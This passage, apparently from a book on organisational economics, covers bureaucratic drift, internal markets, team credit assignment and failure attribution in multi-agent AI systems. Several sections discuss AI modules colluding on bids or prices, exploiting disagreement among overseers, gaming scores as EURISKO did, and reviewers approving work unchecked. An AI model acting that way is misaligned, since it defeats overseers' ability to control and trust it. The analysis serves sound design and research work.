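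The line model may explain why appointments work so well. Replacing an agency head who wants 9 with one who wants 5 removes the reason for drift without a new law. But Wood and Waterman could not assign appointments at random, and a new government often changes an agency's leaders, budget and instructions at about the same time. The ranking of the tools is therefore less certain than the finding that agencies respond to them.

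An agency can respond to politicians and still drift from the law. If it relaxes its enforcement when a new president's appointee takes over, the president has controlled it successfully, but it may have moved away from what the politicians who wrote the law intended. Wood and Waterman provide strong evidence that agencies do not simply ignore politicians, but much weaker evidence about how far agencies are from their original mandates.

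The response may not last either. An earlier study by Wood (1988) examined how the Environmental Protection Agency enforced the Clean Air Act. According to Wikisum's *Wood*, a set of student notes on the study, pressure from the Reagan administration reduced regulation only temporarily.

*Political Control, Bureaucratic Responsiveness, and Agency Structure*, a doctoral dissertation, uses 50 structural features to measure the independence of 321 federal agencies, and draws on federal executives' views of how responsive their agencies are. Agencies with several missions put the president's demands before those of Congress, and agencies insulated by law from political review were less likely to do what politicians required of them. This fits the trade-off between the two kinds of drift, though executives may describe their own agencies as more obedient than they are. Congress may also choose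 to insulate the agencies it expects to have the most trouble with, in which case insulation would not be the only cause of the difference.

*Executive Coalition Building*, which uses data on dozens of agencies over seventeen years, finds that agencies were most likely to form coalitions when they disagreed with the president but agreed with one another. It argues that a coalition signals to overseers that a policy is efficient and worth keeping. That may often be true, but agencies could also use joint support to protect a policy that suits only them.

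Evidence of this kind is hard to interpret. Congress seldom punishes agencies, and as Weingast and Mark Moran pointed out in the 1980s, this could mean either that it has no control over them or that its threats work so well that it rarely needs to carry them out. An agency that follows Congress's wishes out of fear looks the same as one that shares them. Comparing agencies helps only a little because, as *Agency Design and Political Control* notes, an agency's design rarely changes and different agencies' outputs are hard to compare.

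### Reports that improve on the way up

An agency's leaders may not know that it has drifted. Gordon Tullock, who had served as an American diplomat, described in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) how information and orders change as they pass through the ranks. Anthony Downs similarly argued in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967) that officials have to shorten what they pass on and tend to keep whatever reflects well on them.

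Suppose six officials shorten a report in turn, each keeping half the detail. Only one sixty-fourth of the detail is left at the end, even if all of them are honest. Now suppose a project is four months late and each of three officials takes a month off the reported delay to avoid blame. The minister hears that the project is one month late. The missing detail is a loss of information, while the hidden delay comes from a difference in goals. Williamson's model of control loss would combine both into a single number.

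Downs also described how superiors guard against distorted reports. They ask several people the same question, talk directly to junior staff, or discount reports from people who usually exaggerate. A minister who knows that three officials each cut a month from an estimate can add three months back, but the result will be too long if one of them has started reporting accurately.

Tullock and Downs relied on reasoning and on how organisations appeared to work, and neither measured how much of a message is lost at each rank. Their accounts are plausible but do not prove that distortion limits an agency's size. Canbäck's results on management levels in companies were also inconclusive.

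### Several overseers for one AI

In the line model, an agent can drift only if it has its own preference and several overseers who disagree. Both conditions could hold for an AI system. Training may leave it with tendencies nobody intended, and its overseers might be the developer who trained it, an operator (a business that builds a service on it) and the service's users. A bank's assistant, for example, may have to follow the developer's rules about risky advice, the bank's instruction to recommend its own accounts, and a customer's request for the best rate anywhere. This is an analogy, because the evidence on drift comes from agencies that people run, and no known study tests the line model on AI.

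The analogy is weakest where one overseer can act alone. A bank that dislikes its assistant's behaviour can rewrite its instructions without asking the customer, and the developer can retrain the model without asking the bank. In the pollution example, the agency reached 7 only because the House could not restore 5 by itself. The model would fit an AI system better if several overseers had to agree before correcting it, as might happen if several governments controlled it jointly. The governments could reduce the danger by letting any one of them restore an agreed earlier version, while still requiring joint consent for a new one. However, one government could then also undo a change that the others considered an improvement.

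The same reasoning applies inside a very large AI. A module that answers to one coordinating instance cannot exploit disagreement among its overseers, so any drift could only come from what that instance misses or decides is not worth correcting. If two coordinating instances give a module conflicting instructions and neither can overrule the other, the module has more room to drift. A developer can avoid this by making one instance responsible for each module, although the developer and users above that instance may still disagree with each other.

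Wood and Waterman's finding about appointments may also have a counterpart in AI systems. Retraining or replacing a model changes the system's tendencies and might steer it more reliably than adjusting its computing budget. Copies that share an unintended aim resemble the agencies that formed coalitions, in that they agree with one another but not with their overseer. Whether they would cooperate against the overseer's wishes cannot be settled from the political evidence and would have to be tested in experiments on AI agents.

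Coalitional drift can occur even when the modules have no bad tendencies. Suppose a developer starts a month-long programming job and changes the specification after two weeks. Modules that read the original brief may keep following it faithfully while newer modules build something different. Giving the latest instruction priority solves this problem, but it also lets a careless or malicious person who joins later redirect the whole job. Requiring the original author to approve changes prevents this, but it delays legitimate corrections when the author is unavailable.

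## Markets tried inside firms and inside computers

Government agencies rarely have customers who can take their money elsewhere, so their overseers judge them by reports and complaints. A firm's head office has a similar problem with its divisions, but it can also set up an internal market, which uses prices or bids to allocate work or resources within an organisation or computer system.

People who face a price can often make a good decision without knowing the reasons for it. *Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) applies this to a program that can either store the result of a calculation or recalculate it each time. If each calculation costs half a penny and other programs request the result ten times an hour, storing it saves 5p an hour in calculation. The program should therefore keep the result while memory costs 3p an hour and delete it if the price rises to 6p. The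 program needs no information about why memory has become scarce, and the owner of the memory doesn't need to know how often other programs request the result.

Prices also give each unit high-powered incentives, because it keeps whatever it earns above its costs. Oticon, a Danish maker of hearing aids, tried harder than most companies to get these benefits.

### Choosing projects at Oticon

Oticon's share of the world market fell from 15% in 1979 to 7% in 1987. A new chief executive, Lars Kolind, cut costs, then reorganised the headquarters in August 1991 into what he called the "spaghetti organisation". *Selective Intervention and Internal Hybrids* (Foss, 2001) describes how it worked. Kolind abolished departments and most job titles. Any employee could propose a project, and project leaders advertised for colleagues on an electronic notice board. Staff chose which projects to join, and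 at first each had to hold at least three jobs, two of them outside their main skill. Project leaders competed for people and negotiated their pay.

A committee of Kolind and three other managers approved each project and reviewed it every three months. To be approved, a project had to fit Oticon's business and show a profit over three years after discounting future income at 30% a year. A project that cost 1 million kroner at the start and earned nothing until the end of the third year therefore had to bring in about 2.2 million.

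Oticon halved its product development time, and by 1993 half its sales came from products less than three years old. Its return on equity rose from −1.5% in 1991 to 37% in 1993. But there was no comparison company, and some of the new products grew out of work the old organisation had begun as early as 1979 and then shelved.

The committee kept the power to stop a project or move its staff at any time, and used it often. It saw little point in writing general plans that would soon be out of date, so it stepped into projects directly. Staff who had heard a great deal about their freedom grew frustrated, and in 1995 they complained at a meeting announced as "Take shots at top management!" From 1996 Oticon grouped its projects under three business teams. Managers began to appoint project leaders and limited the leaders' control over pay, and the company closed the electronic job market. It also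 examined projects more carefully before approving them, and seldom stopped one afterwards.

Foss regards this as a failure of selective intervention, because the committee never bound itself to leave approved projects alone. The published version of *Selective Intervention and Internal Hybrids* (2003) attributes a severe loss of motivation to "frequent managerial meddling". Another possible explanation is that Oticon copied many features of a market but did not put a price on its employees' time. About 70 projects ran at once, and the committee kept records of only the largest 10 to 20. Project leaders lost people to rival projects halfway through, and many employees signed up for more work than they had hours for. If each project had paid for its engineers out of a fixed budget, the most popular engineers would have become expensive, and leaders would have had to decide how much they needed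 them.

Foss thinks better project management could have solved these problems without a reorganisation, so he gives more weight to the meddling. Some projects also withheld knowledge from their competitors, and some teams lobbied the committee. We cannot tell from a single company which of these problems mattered most. The retreat also does not prove that the experiment was a mistake, since Oticon's return on equity was still 24% in 1996 and reached 54% in 1999. Foss suggests that a firm may gain from a loose structure for a few years even if the structure cannot last.

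In a system of modules, cancelling a project would mainly waste the computation already spent on it. Withheld knowledge could be a problem in software too, because two modules rewarded for beating each other have no reason to share a useful discovery.

### Software that pays rent

Miller and Drexler proposed running computer systems as markets, which they called agoric systems after the agora, the ancient Greek meeting place and market. The traders are software objects, which can be anything from a short routine to a large database. An object cannot read or alter another object's contents. It can contact another object only if its creator gave it access, if it received access in a message, or if it created the other object. These rules serve the same purpose as property law, but they can make theft impossible rather than only punish it.

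Machines have owners, who charge objects for processor time and storage. Each object passes its costs on to whoever uses it and may add a royalty. For example, a user asks a planning program for a delivery route. The planner buys a map search for 3p from another object, which spent 2p of that on processor time. The planner spends 1p on its own processor time, adds a royalty of 1p, and charges the user 5p. If the user owns the machine and all the programs, the payments all return to the user and serve only as a record of what each step cost.

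Drexler and Miller's *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (1988) describes a system that auctions each short slice of processor time to the highest bidder. A program can change its bid only while it is running, so a program that bid too little would never run and could never raise its bid. Drexler and Miller compared this to auctioning wake-up pills to people who are asleep. They solved it by making bids rise automatically while programs wait. If a slice costs about 20 credits and a program's bid climbs from zero by 2 credits per slice, the program runs roughly once every ten slices. An urgent program can choose a faster rise, which gets it more time but usually at a higher price per slice.

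Objects also pay rent for the storage they occupy, and the landlord deletes any object that cannot pay. A popular object can pay out of its fees, while one that is rarely needed can charge its users a retainer. Rent clears away groups of abandoned objects that refer only to one another, because such a group earns nothing from outside and runs out of money. An ordinary system may keep the group indefinitely if its members sit on machines belonging to companies that do not trust one another.

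In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler expected small objects to combine into "firms," as in Coase's theory, to avoid the overhead of negotiating a sale for every step. They used the same reasoning to explain why nobody had built such markets by 1988. Programs were still small enough for one person or a close-knit team to plan, and the accounting was not worth the trouble.

### Two slots and three modules

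An auction of processor time can reward honest bids. Suppose three modules each need one slot and there are only two. A slot is worth 10 credits to a testing module, 7 to a search module and 4 to a formatting module. The modules submit sealed bids, and the two highest bidders each get a slot and pay the highest losing bid, the same rule Drexler and Miller use to set the rent for storage. If each module bids what a slot is worth to it, testing and search win and pay 4 credits each, for net gains of 6 and 3 credits.

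The table shows what happens if the search module bids something else while the others bid honestly.

| Search module's bid | Modules that win | Price per slot | Search module's gain | Total value of the slots to the winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Testing, search | 4 | 3 | 17 |
| 7 (honest) | Testing, search | 4 | 3 | 17 |
| 5 | Testing, search | 4 | 3 | 17 |
| 3 | Testing, formatting | 3 | 0 | 14 |

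The search module's bid decides whether it wins but not what it pays, so it cannot gain by misstating the slot's value. Neither can the formatting module, which could win a slot by bidding 8 but would pay 7 credits for something worth 4. If winners paid their own bids, the search module would try to bid slightly more than 4. Whenever it bid too low to win, the slot would go to less valuable work.

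Honest bidding is no longer the best policy when one module wants several slots. Suppose a second slot is worth 8 credits to the testing module. If it bids honestly for both, it wins both and pays 7 credits for each, the search module's losing bid, gaining 4. If it bids for only one, the price falls to 4 credits and it gains 6. The other slot then goes to the search module, where it is worth 7 instead of 8. The testing module is exercising market power, and a module's incentive to do this rises with its share of total demand.

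The modules could also collude. If the formatting module agrees to bid nothing in return for a share of the savings, the price falls to zero. The right modules still get the slots, but a developer who uses the price to decide whether to buy more processors would conclude that the system has plenty.

Laboratory evidence suggests this danger is real. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices for competing sellers. The models soon charged above competitive prices without being told to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how much more they charged. Modules that run on one model might collude even more easily, since each can predict the others' reasoning from its own.

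### Markets for computer time

Computer users were bidding for computer time long before Miller and Drexler wrote. Ivan Sutherland's 1968 paper *A Futures Market in Computer Time* describes a system in which people who shared a PDP-1 computer bid for hours on it in an invented currency. More important projects received larger budgets. The price rose at popular times, so people with flexible work had a reason to use the machine when few others wanted it. Because the bidders were the users, each could judge how badly they needed a particular time slot.

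*Spawn* (Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, 1992) describes a system in which programs bid for time on a network of office workstations at Xerox. Each idle machine auctioned its next slice of time to the highest bidder, who paid the second-highest bid. The machine chose the winner only when the current slice was almost over, so late bids counted. The programs were mostly large simulations that could split into many parts. They spread to more machines when time was cheap and shrank to fewer when it was expensive.

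Spawn also kept programs from gaining extra computer time by splitting into parts. Many computers share their time equally among running programs. If ten programs share a machine and one splits into ten parts, its share rises from 10% to about 53%. In Spawn, the parts had to divide the original program's money among themselves, so splitting brought no extra funds. A developer whose modules can start copies of themselves would need a similar rule.

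Waldspurger and colleagues concluded that funding worked very well for giving some programs priority, and that prices could manage resources in a real network. But their experiments mostly used simulations whose parts are nearly independent, and so easy to spread over whatever machines are free. They also warned that markets of programs may be less stable than markets of people, because programs react faster and may all follow similar rules. Earlier studies of such systems had found large swings and even chaotic behaviour. For example, if a thousand copies of a program all responded to a low price by starting more work, they could drive the price up and then all stop together.

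*Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (2009), by Murray Stokely and colleagues, describes an internal market that Google tried, in which engineering teams bid for long-term quotas of computing resources in particular groups of machines. The system raised prices until demand matched supply, and set higher starting prices where machines were already busy. Teams moved from crowded groups of machines to emptier ones, but some paid large premiums to stay because adapting their software would have taken engineers' time. Prices thus brought out local knowledge about which teams could move easily, which a central planner would have had trouble getting. The results were preliminary, though, and teams may spend internal money more freely than real money.

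Such markets remained rare. In 2005, Shneidman, Ng and colleagues pointed out in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* that earlier markets had never had a real field test and that their designers had often created the shortages artificially. Users also found it hard to predict how much computing a job would need, or to put a value on four hours of processor time a week before a deadline. When markets used invented currencies, heavy users ran out, other people hoarded, and each newcomer's starting allowance added to inflation. Shneidman and colleagues thought that people might prefer an easier system, such as first come, first served.

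Bidding among modules would avoid the tedium it causes people, but it would still use computation. If a module based on a language model spends 500 tokens working out each bid and ten modules bid for every job, each auction uses 5,000 tokens. That is 2.5 times the tokens used by a 2,000-token job, but only 2.5% of those used by a 200,000-token job. Modules may also be no better than people at judging what their work is worth. A testing module, for example, cannot determine how valuable its next test will be until the test has run and either found a fault or not.

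### Modules that learn to earn

In all these systems, people decided how much money each program had. A more ambitious idea is to let modules earn money from one another and to train or select them according to what they earn. Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO showed in the early 1980s how this can go wrong. EURISKO consisted of rules of thumb that created and judged other rules, and rules with high scores received more processor time. Miller and Drexler (1988) recount in *Comparative Ecology* that one rule reached the maximum score by listing itself as a creator of other rules that scored well. Lenat limited the problem by preventing the program from changing some of the judging rules, so those rules could no longer improve.

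Miller and Drexler proposed a currency that no software object can create. In EURISKO, two rules could raise both their scores by rating each other highly. If they have to pay each other instead, their combined wealth stays the same and charges for processor time gradually use it up, so they can survive only if someone outside the pair pays them.

This rule only stops modules from creating money out of nothing. A module that finds an easy way to satisfy whoever pays still earns money it does not deserve. Miller and Drexler listed fraud, monopoly and shared benefits as problems that simple ownership rules would not remove. A computer can easily verify a payment, but checking that the buyer received good work may require a full understanding of the job.

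In the 1990s, Eric Baum built a learning system on similar principles, called the Hayek machine. Its modules bid for control of a task. The winner pays its bid to the module that had control before, acts on the task, and puts control up for sale again. The module in control when the task is finished collects the reward. Modules that run out of money disappear, and rich ones create new modules.

The payments reward early work. Suppose a faulty program will earn 100 credits once it works. One module buys control of the program for 10 credits and locates the fault. A second pays 60 for the program and repairs it, and a third pays 90 for the repaired version, tests it and collects the 100. The first module gains 50 credits, the second 30 and the third 10, and no central judge has to decide how much locating the fault was worth. If the first module points to the wrong line, no other module will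 pay much for the program, and the first module loses credits.

Baum and Igor Durdanovic report in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (2000) that the machine started from random code and learned to rearrange blocks into a required stack. It solved almost all random problems with stacks 200 blocks high, while the competing methods they tried managed stacks of at most 8. It also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube. These results are the best evidence that a market can organise simple modules into something much more capable. But the tasks were puzzles in which the computer could measure success exactly, so the modules had little chance to earn money for bad work.

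*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang et al., 2020) applied the idea to neural networks. Its modules also buy and sell the right to act on the current state of a task, but the winner pays the second-highest bid, which makes honest bids worthwhile. This can leave the seller underpaid. If the repaired program is worth 100 credits to the only good tester and 20 to the next bidder, the repairer receives 20 and has no reason to spend 60 on the repair. Chang and colleagues therefore gave every module a duplicate. The two good testers both bid 100, so the repairer receives the full 100.

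They proved that when modules are paid in this way, the best solution for the whole system is an equilibrium, meaning that no module could gain by changing its behaviour alone. A system may have several equilibria, however, and the proof does not guarantee that learning will reach the best one. They tested the method on small learning problems, so how well it would work among thousands of large models is unknown.

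Both systems train each module to increase its own earnings. Copies of one model might otherwise have shared a goal, so a developer who sets up such a market may introduce differences in goals that copying could have avoided. For example, suppose an index of the project's files would save each of ten modules 3 credits and cost 12 credits to build. The index would save the group 30 credits, but no module will pay 12 to save 3. Modules trained on the group's total would have a reason to build it.

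Splitting the bill does not fully solve this. In an example from Drexler and Miller, an object charges its users equal shares of its rent, so three users each pay 10 credits toward a rent of 30. If two of them connect through a middleman, the object counts only two users and charges the middleman and the honest user 15 each. The pair behind the middleman then pay only 7.50 each. Drexler and Miller proposed treating early payments as an investment, repaid from a surcharge on later use, but someone must then estimate how much use there will be.

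### Markets of AI agents

Recent writers have returned to these ideas because AI agents can now negotiate in ordinary language. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect AI agents to trade with one another faster than people can supervise. They recommend designing such markets deliberately and deciding how far to separate them from the human economy, so that a crash in one need not spread to the other. They also suggest giving each person's AI agent the same starting budget, so that auctions do not simply favour the rich. The paper does not test these designs.

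*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft, tested a simulated market where AI agents bought for customers and others sold for businesses. The best models came close to the best possible result when the search tool gave them good options, but did much worse as the market grew. All the models tended to accept the first offer, so speed gave sellers 10 to 30 times as much advantage as quality did. In an internal market with this bias, modules that bid quickly would beat modules that do better work. A developer could avoid the worst of this bias by collecting all the bids before any module or coordinating instance sees them, as Spawn's auctions did.

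*Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) proposes using competition among modules to keep a whole AI system well behaved. One model would contain five modules, for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation, which would compete for computing resources. If a module helped produce an invented answer that contradicted stored facts, the knowledge and rules modules would penalize it, and it would receive fewer resources afterwards. Each module would then lose least by working honestly. Chai also uses Coase's rule to limit the number of modules, because making every small part compete would use more computation than it saved.

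The proposal offers no experiment, and its central step is the hardest. The system penalizes an invented answer only if some module detects that it is false. If no stored fact contradicts the answer, inventing it brings no penalty and saves the work of finding the truth. Chai acknowledges that the system's designers must also decide which kinds of behaviour to penalize.

Chai describes two ways such a market could fail even if its rules work as written. All the modules might settle on bland answers that take few resources to produce and draw no objections from other modules, and none would gain by being the first to put more into its answers. Or one module might capture a growing share of resources without improving the results. Chai suggests that people watch for this by comparing each module's share with the system's performance. That comparison needs a measure of performance that the modules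 cannot influence, and a developer who had one could also use it to train them directly.

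## Sharing out credit in teams: theory and machine-learning experiments

Even an accurate score for a whole system does not show how much each module contributed. Firms face the same difficulty whenever people produce something together. In 1972 the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz gave the example of two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck. Nobody can work out each man's contribution from the total weight they load in a day. If they split the pay equally, a man who slacks off gets all the benefit of the extra rest but bears only half of the lost pay.

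Alchian and Demsetz thought this was why firms have bosses. A monitor specialises in watching the team but could slacken too, so their solution was to pay the other members agreed wages and let the monitor keep whatever remains. If a loading team earns £1,000 a day and its wages come to £850, the monitor keeps £150. Putting a stop to slacking that costs the team £50 a day would raise this to £200. The monitor also needs the right to hire and dismiss members and to sell the position, which makes the monitor much like the owner of a small business.

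A reviewing module has no leftover profit to keep, so its incentive to review well has to come from training. If a developer rewards it for the number of results it processes, it may learn to approve them without checking. Rewarding it for catching errors and penalising it for errors that surface later comes closer to the incentive Alchian and Demsetz described.

### Holding the output back

Bengt Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) proves that no way of dividing a team's output can, by itself, get every member to work as hard as would be best for the team. In his model, nobody can see how hard each member works, so pay can depend only on the team's total output. Each member wants only higher pay and less effort for themselves, and the team shares out exactly what it produces. Under these conditions, if everyone works as hard as would be best for the team, at least one member gains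 by doing less.

Border's *Moral hazard in teams* (2004) sets out the proof in full. At the best effort levels, anyone who slackens slightly saves effort worth about as much to them as the output lost. Suppose someone slackens and output falls by £1. That person has saved about £1 worth of effort, so deterring them requires a pay cut of at least £1. But nobody knows who slackened, so everyone's pay must fall by £1. In a team of ten, total pay must fall by £10 although output has fallen by only £1. The team would have to leave £9 of its output undistributed, which the sharing rule forbids. Border notes that a common shorter proof covers only rules under which pay changes smoothly with output, while this one also covers sudden bonuses and penalties.

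For example, suppose each unit of effort adds £1 to the output of a team of ten, and effort *e* costs a member *e*²/2 pounds. The best effort is 1, where the marginal cost of effort equals the £1 it adds. The team then produces £10 at a cost of £5, leaving a surplus of £5. If the members share output equally, each receives only 10p of every extra pound they produce, so each stops at an effort of 0.1. The team then produces £1, with a surplus of 95p. Adding members does not raise output. In a team of a thousand, each member would supply 0.001, and the team would still produce £1, as much as one person working alone.

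An outsider can solve the problem without watching anyone by promising each member 60p if output reaches £10 and nothing if it falls short. Full effort costs a member 50p, so each gains 10p by working if the others do, and the outsider keeps £4. Alchian and Demsetz described an owner who watches the team, whereas in Holmstrom's theory the owner is useful because they can hold money back.

The scheme breaks down if every member expects the others to slack off, because then nobody has a reason to work. The outsider also does better when the team narrowly fails. If output is £9.90, the outsider keeps all of it instead of £4, and so has a reason to bribe one member to slack off. Mukesh Eswaran and Ashok Kotwal raised this bribery objection in 1984.

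Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that holding output back does not generally produce the best effort when members dislike risk. He proposed a "massacre" contract, which punishes every member but one when output is low and gives the proceeds to the one it spares. The money stays in the team, and the gamble deters people who dislike risk from shirking, though it would not deter modules that are indifferent to risk.

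Holmstrom (1981, working-paper version) found that making team members compete helps only as a way to extract information. Comparing two drivers on the same road helps an employer judge whether traffic caused a late delivery, but ranking modules that do unrelated work would reveal little about any of them.

The constraint in Holmstrom's proof does not apply to a developer. A training reward is only a number, so the developer can give the team's whole score to every module. In the example, each of the ten modules would receive one point for every unit it added, so it would choose an effort of 1. An employer who tried this would have to pay ten times what the team produced.

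### Why a shared score teaches slowly

Giving every module the whole score removes the incentive to shirk, but it does not identify which of a module's actions helped. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that led to a high score more likely. In a team, this raises the problem of credit assignment, or working out how much each part contributed to a joint result.

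Suppose a module discovers a method that adds one point to the team's score. The other modules are also trying things out, which causes random swings in the score that make the improvement harder to detect as the team grows. Rasmusen and Zenger describe employers who have the same trouble spotting one idle worker in a large team. The number of trials needed to detect the improvement grows in proportion to the number of other modules, and each trial runs the whole team, so a team ten times as large needs roughly a hundred times as much computation. This happens even though no module shirks or has any goal except a high team score.

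### Measuring one module's part

Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, then at NASA, developed what researchers now call difference rewards. Each module's reward is the team's score minus the score the team would have had without that module:

*D*ᵢ = *G*(all modules) − *G*(all modules except *i*)

The second term does not depend on what module *i* does, so any action by the module that raises the team's score raises its own reward by the same amount. Subtracting this term also removes much of the random variation that the other modules cause.

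COMA, a method that Jakob Foerster and colleagues at Oxford published in 2018, compares what a module did with what it might have done instead. A separate network, the critic, learns to predict the team's score *Q* from the actions of all the modules. The credit for module *i* is then

*A*ᵢ = *Q*(*u*) − Σ π(*u*ᵢ′) *Q*(*u*₋ᵢ, *u*ᵢ′)

Here *u* is the set of actions the modules took, *u*₋ᵢ is the same set without module *i*'s action, and π(*u*ᵢ′) is the probability that module *i* would have chosen the alternative *u*ᵢ′. Suppose a writing module works carefully 60% of the time, for a predicted team score of 80, and quickly 40% of the time, for a predicted score of 50. The average predicted score is 68, so careful work gets a credit of 12 and quick work gets −18. Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in small battles in the video game StarCraft, where it did better on average than similar methods.

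The Shapley value, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig used to divide the takings of their cafés, averages what a module adds over every order in which the modules could join the team. It can give quite different results from a difference reward. Suppose two search modules find the same document and a writing module turns it into a report. The report scores 80 whether the writer gets the document from one search module or both. The document alone scores 20, and the writer alone scores 0.

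| Module | Team's whole score | Difference reward | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search module | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Second search module | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Writing module | 80 | 60 | 40 |

Removing one search module leaves the team's result unchanged because the other found the same document, so each has a difference reward of zero. A search module adds 20 in each of the two orders where it comes first, 80 in the one order where only the writer comes before it, and nothing in the other three. Its Shapley value is the average over all six orders, 120/6 = 20.

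When two search modules duplicate each other, each gets a difference reward of zero, which correctly shows that one of them is redundant. But a developer who removed every module with a reward of zero would remove both, and the score would fall to zero. The Shapley value avoids that mistake but does not reveal the duplication.

These methods also need very different amounts of computation. Difference rewards need one extra run of the job for each module, while exact Shapley values need a run for every possible subset of the modules.

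| Modules | Runs for difference rewards | Runs for exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | about 1 million |
| 100 | 101 | about 10³⁰ |

Estimating Shapley values from 50 random orders would cut the last figure to about 5,000 runs. Even that may be too few, because a language model's behavior can vary between identical runs. If the score varies by 10 points, one comparison is not enough to detect a contribution of 5 points.

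COMA needs no extra runs, because the critic predicts the scores. But the critic has to learn how the score depends on the combined actions of all the modules, which becomes harder as the team grows. COMA also averages over every action a module could take, which is practical for a StarCraft unit with a short list of moves. A language model could write almost any text, so a developer can only sample a few alternatives.

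Some recent methods for language models use less computation by making fewer comparisons. *COLLATOR* (2026) describes training an orchestrator, the model that plans the team's work, by changing a single entry in its plan and comparing the rewards. Other methods, such as the one in *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026), avoid reruns by using bids to pass credit from each AI agent back to the one before it.

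### Finding the AI agent that failed

Developers also need to assign blame when a team fails. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do this from a log of the team's work. They collected 184 failures from 127 teams of AI agents. Some came from a hand-built team of five, and the rest from teams that a program had assembled for each task.

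Three experts marked the decisive error in each log, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. This took them about 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15–30% of their initial labels.

GPT-4o named the right AI agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once. Its best method for finding the exact step was to read the log one step at a time, which succeeded 14.2% of the time. Random guessing, averaged the same way, would have scored about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step, so GPT-4o was useful for finding the agent but almost useless for finding the step. Accuracy fell as logs grew longer, and hardly any method found the right step in logs of around 100 steps or more.

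Later work has improved on this considerably. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) automatically produced over 2,000 labelled failures. In failed runs, a model corrected one step at a time and reran the rest until the team succeeded. In successful runs, it inserted a fault and kept the cases where the team then failed. The researchers trained a small model on these examples, and its feedback raised the performance of existing teams by 4.8–14.2%.

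*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) again used GPT-4o, but first had it trace how mistakes passed from one step to the next. The model then picked at most four suspect steps and judged which correction would have made the run succeed. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked newer models directly, including Anthropic's Opus 5. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

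| Method | AI agent, hand-built team | Step, hand-built team | AI agent, assembled teams | Step, assembled teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4o reading the whole log | 53.4 | 3.5 | 51.1 | 13.5 |
| AgenTracer | 63.8 | 20.7 | 63.7 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4o tracing errors | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Opus 5 | 82.1 | 35.7 | 66.7 | 50.8 |

The trend is clear, but small differences mean little. Liao and colleagues improved on the previous best result for steps in the hand-built team by 3.45 percentage points, or two logs out of 58. The scores that Zheng and colleagues report for that team are consistent with a test on only 28 logs, where each log changes the score by 3.6 points.

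Part of the remaining difficulty is that the logs record what each AI agent wrote but not what it was given to read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, built a set of 220 failures with complete records. A model given these records and the correct answer to the task named the responsible component 65.9% of the time and the responsible step 30.3% of the time. Hiding the agents' inputs and the description of the team lowered these figures to about 54% and 17%. Letting the model rerun parts of the job raised accuracy on steps only to 33.3%. The results with complete records are the better guide for a large AI, because its developer can keep such records.

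When an AI agent makes an error and a reviewer misses it, Chen and colleagues blame the reviewer if catching the error was the reviewer's job. Others might reasonably blame the agent that made the error. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts differed over the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect a team to search the web first, while another thinks it could just as well start by writing code. Language models that answered several times named many of the same steps as the experts, so tests that accept only one answer probably understate what models can do. The experts' disagreement also suggests that many failures have no single step to blame.

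Occasional mistakes about blame may not matter much for training, because they tend to average out over many runs. Zhang, Yin and colleagues found that even their weak methods correctly identified which member of the hand-built team caused the most failures overall. Consistent mistakes would not average out. For example, if a model usually blames the AI agent that reports a problem instead of the one that caused it, training on its judgements would teach agents not to report problems.

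All these teams were small, and those assembled by a program worked for at most ten steps, so their results do not show how well a model could find the source of a failure among a thousand modules.

### Training the orchestrator and its sub-agents together

A developer can avoid part of the credit problem by training only the orchestrator. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes one such system, Puppeteer, whose sub-agents stay fixed while the orchestrator learns which of them should act next. The developer then uses the team's score to train only one model, but the sub-agents never improve.

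Training both a planning model and its workers can work better than training only one of them. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) reports an experiment that gave them credit based on Shapley values. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, accuracy started at 47.0%. It rose to 47.6% when only the planner received this credit, 48.0% when only the workers did, and 50.8% when both did.

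Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a main AI agent and its sub-agents together on research questions in *From Delegation to Coordination*. Both roles run the same model. The main agent sends out sub-tasks, and each sub-agent searches the web and returns a report. Only a correct final answer earns a reward, with no bonus for speed or for using less computation.

The team attempts each question four times, and an attempt earns positive credit if it does better than the average of the four and negative credit if it does worse. The main AI agent always receives this credit. For the sub-agents, a separate model judges whether each report was helpful, neutral or harmful. A helpful report cannot receive negative credit when the team fails, and a harmful one cannot receive positive credit when the team succeeds. The judge is given the correct answer but not the team's, and it labels a correct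 guess without evidence as neutral.

Wu and colleagues compared this method with two others on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. All three started from a model that had already been trained on example transcripts. The last column counts only the steps along the longest chain of work, because sub-agents can work at the same time.

| Training | Correct answers | Harmful reports | Steps per question |
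|---|---|---|---|
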